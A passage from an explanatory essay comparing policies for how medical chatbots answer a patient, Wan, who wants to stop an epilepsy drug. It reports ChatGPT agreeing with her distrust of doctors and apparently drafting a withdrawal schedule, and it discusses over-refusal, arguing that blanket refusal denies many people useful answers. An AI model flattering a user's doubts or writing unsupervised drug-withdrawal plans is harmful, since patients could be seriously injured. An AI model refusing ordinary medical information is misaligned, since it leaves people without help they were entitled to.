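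| Personal plan | Writes a schedule and revises it as she reports symptoms | She gets what she asked for without waiting | Nobody examines her, and a mistake directly changes her treatment |

Suppose she returns two weeks later and mentions that she cannot remember part of the previous evening. Under full refusal, the chatbot would decline again and she would learn nothing. Under a policy of giving only general information, it might mention that some seizures cause memory gaps, but the Oxford-led study suggests many people would not apply this to themselves. Under the referral policy, it would tell her that this could be a seizure and that she should contact her clinic urgently. Under the last policy, it would have to decide whether to change the plan without being able to examine her or measure the drug in her blood.

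A serious argument for the personal plan is that some patients will stop whatever anyone tells them, and a gradual plan might be less dangerous than stopping overnight. Health workers use similar reasoning when they give clean needles to people who inject drugs, but those workers usually know that the person is already injecting. A chatbot cannot distinguish a patient who has firmly decided to stop from one who, like Wan, still has doubts, and its schedule may overcome those doubts. A personal plan could also break laws against practising medicine without a licence.

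Full refusal has the opposite weakness, because it treats every user as if she were about to make the worst possible decision. EMARKETER recommends the milder approach of training models to be overly cautious when people discuss symptoms, medication doses or emergencies. That would probably have helped Wan, but it would also send many healthy people to hospital. ChatGPT Health already misjudged about a third of the non-urgent cases in the triage test.

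A chatbot's mistakes about who is in danger do less harm under the referral policy. If 1,000 of a million conversations about medicines involved a dangerous plan, a system that detected 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Refusing to answer after every alarm would deny about 11 people a useful answer for every patient it might protect. Under the referral policy, those 11 people would still get their information, along with unnecessary advice to check with a doctor, though clinics would have to answer more calls.

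The policy should always require a referral, but not an instruction to keep taking the medicine. A patient who develops lamotrigine's dangerous rash needs urgent medical attention, and a chatbot that told her to continue the drug could cause a different kind of injury. Only the prescriber or an emergency doctor can safely decide whether she should stop taking it.

A referral is also more likely to work if it addresses why the person asked. Wan feared that she would speak too slowly in an interview, and simply telling her to see a doctor does not help with that. A chatbot could help her describe the problem to her specialist, mention the interview date and ask about other options. ChatGPT had done almost the same when she wanted to change her antidepressant, and Poolos agreed to adjust that prescription.

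Distrust of doctors makes this harder. When Wan said that she did not trust them, ChatGPT could have suggested a second opinion from another neurologist instead of agreeing with her. No policy can make a patient consult a doctor, but the chatbot can at least keep declining to write the schedule, so that she does not mistake its help for a second medical opinion.

People without a regular doctor lose the most under this policy. A pharmacist or nurse helpline can sometimes help, and someone who may be having seizures can go to an emergency department, but in some places all of these are far away or expensive. For those patients, a better solution may be a service like the one Utah is testing, which has a narrow task and clinicians who check its work. Withdrawing an epilepsy drug would be one of the last tasks to give such a service, because a mistake can kill the patient before anyone notices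 it.
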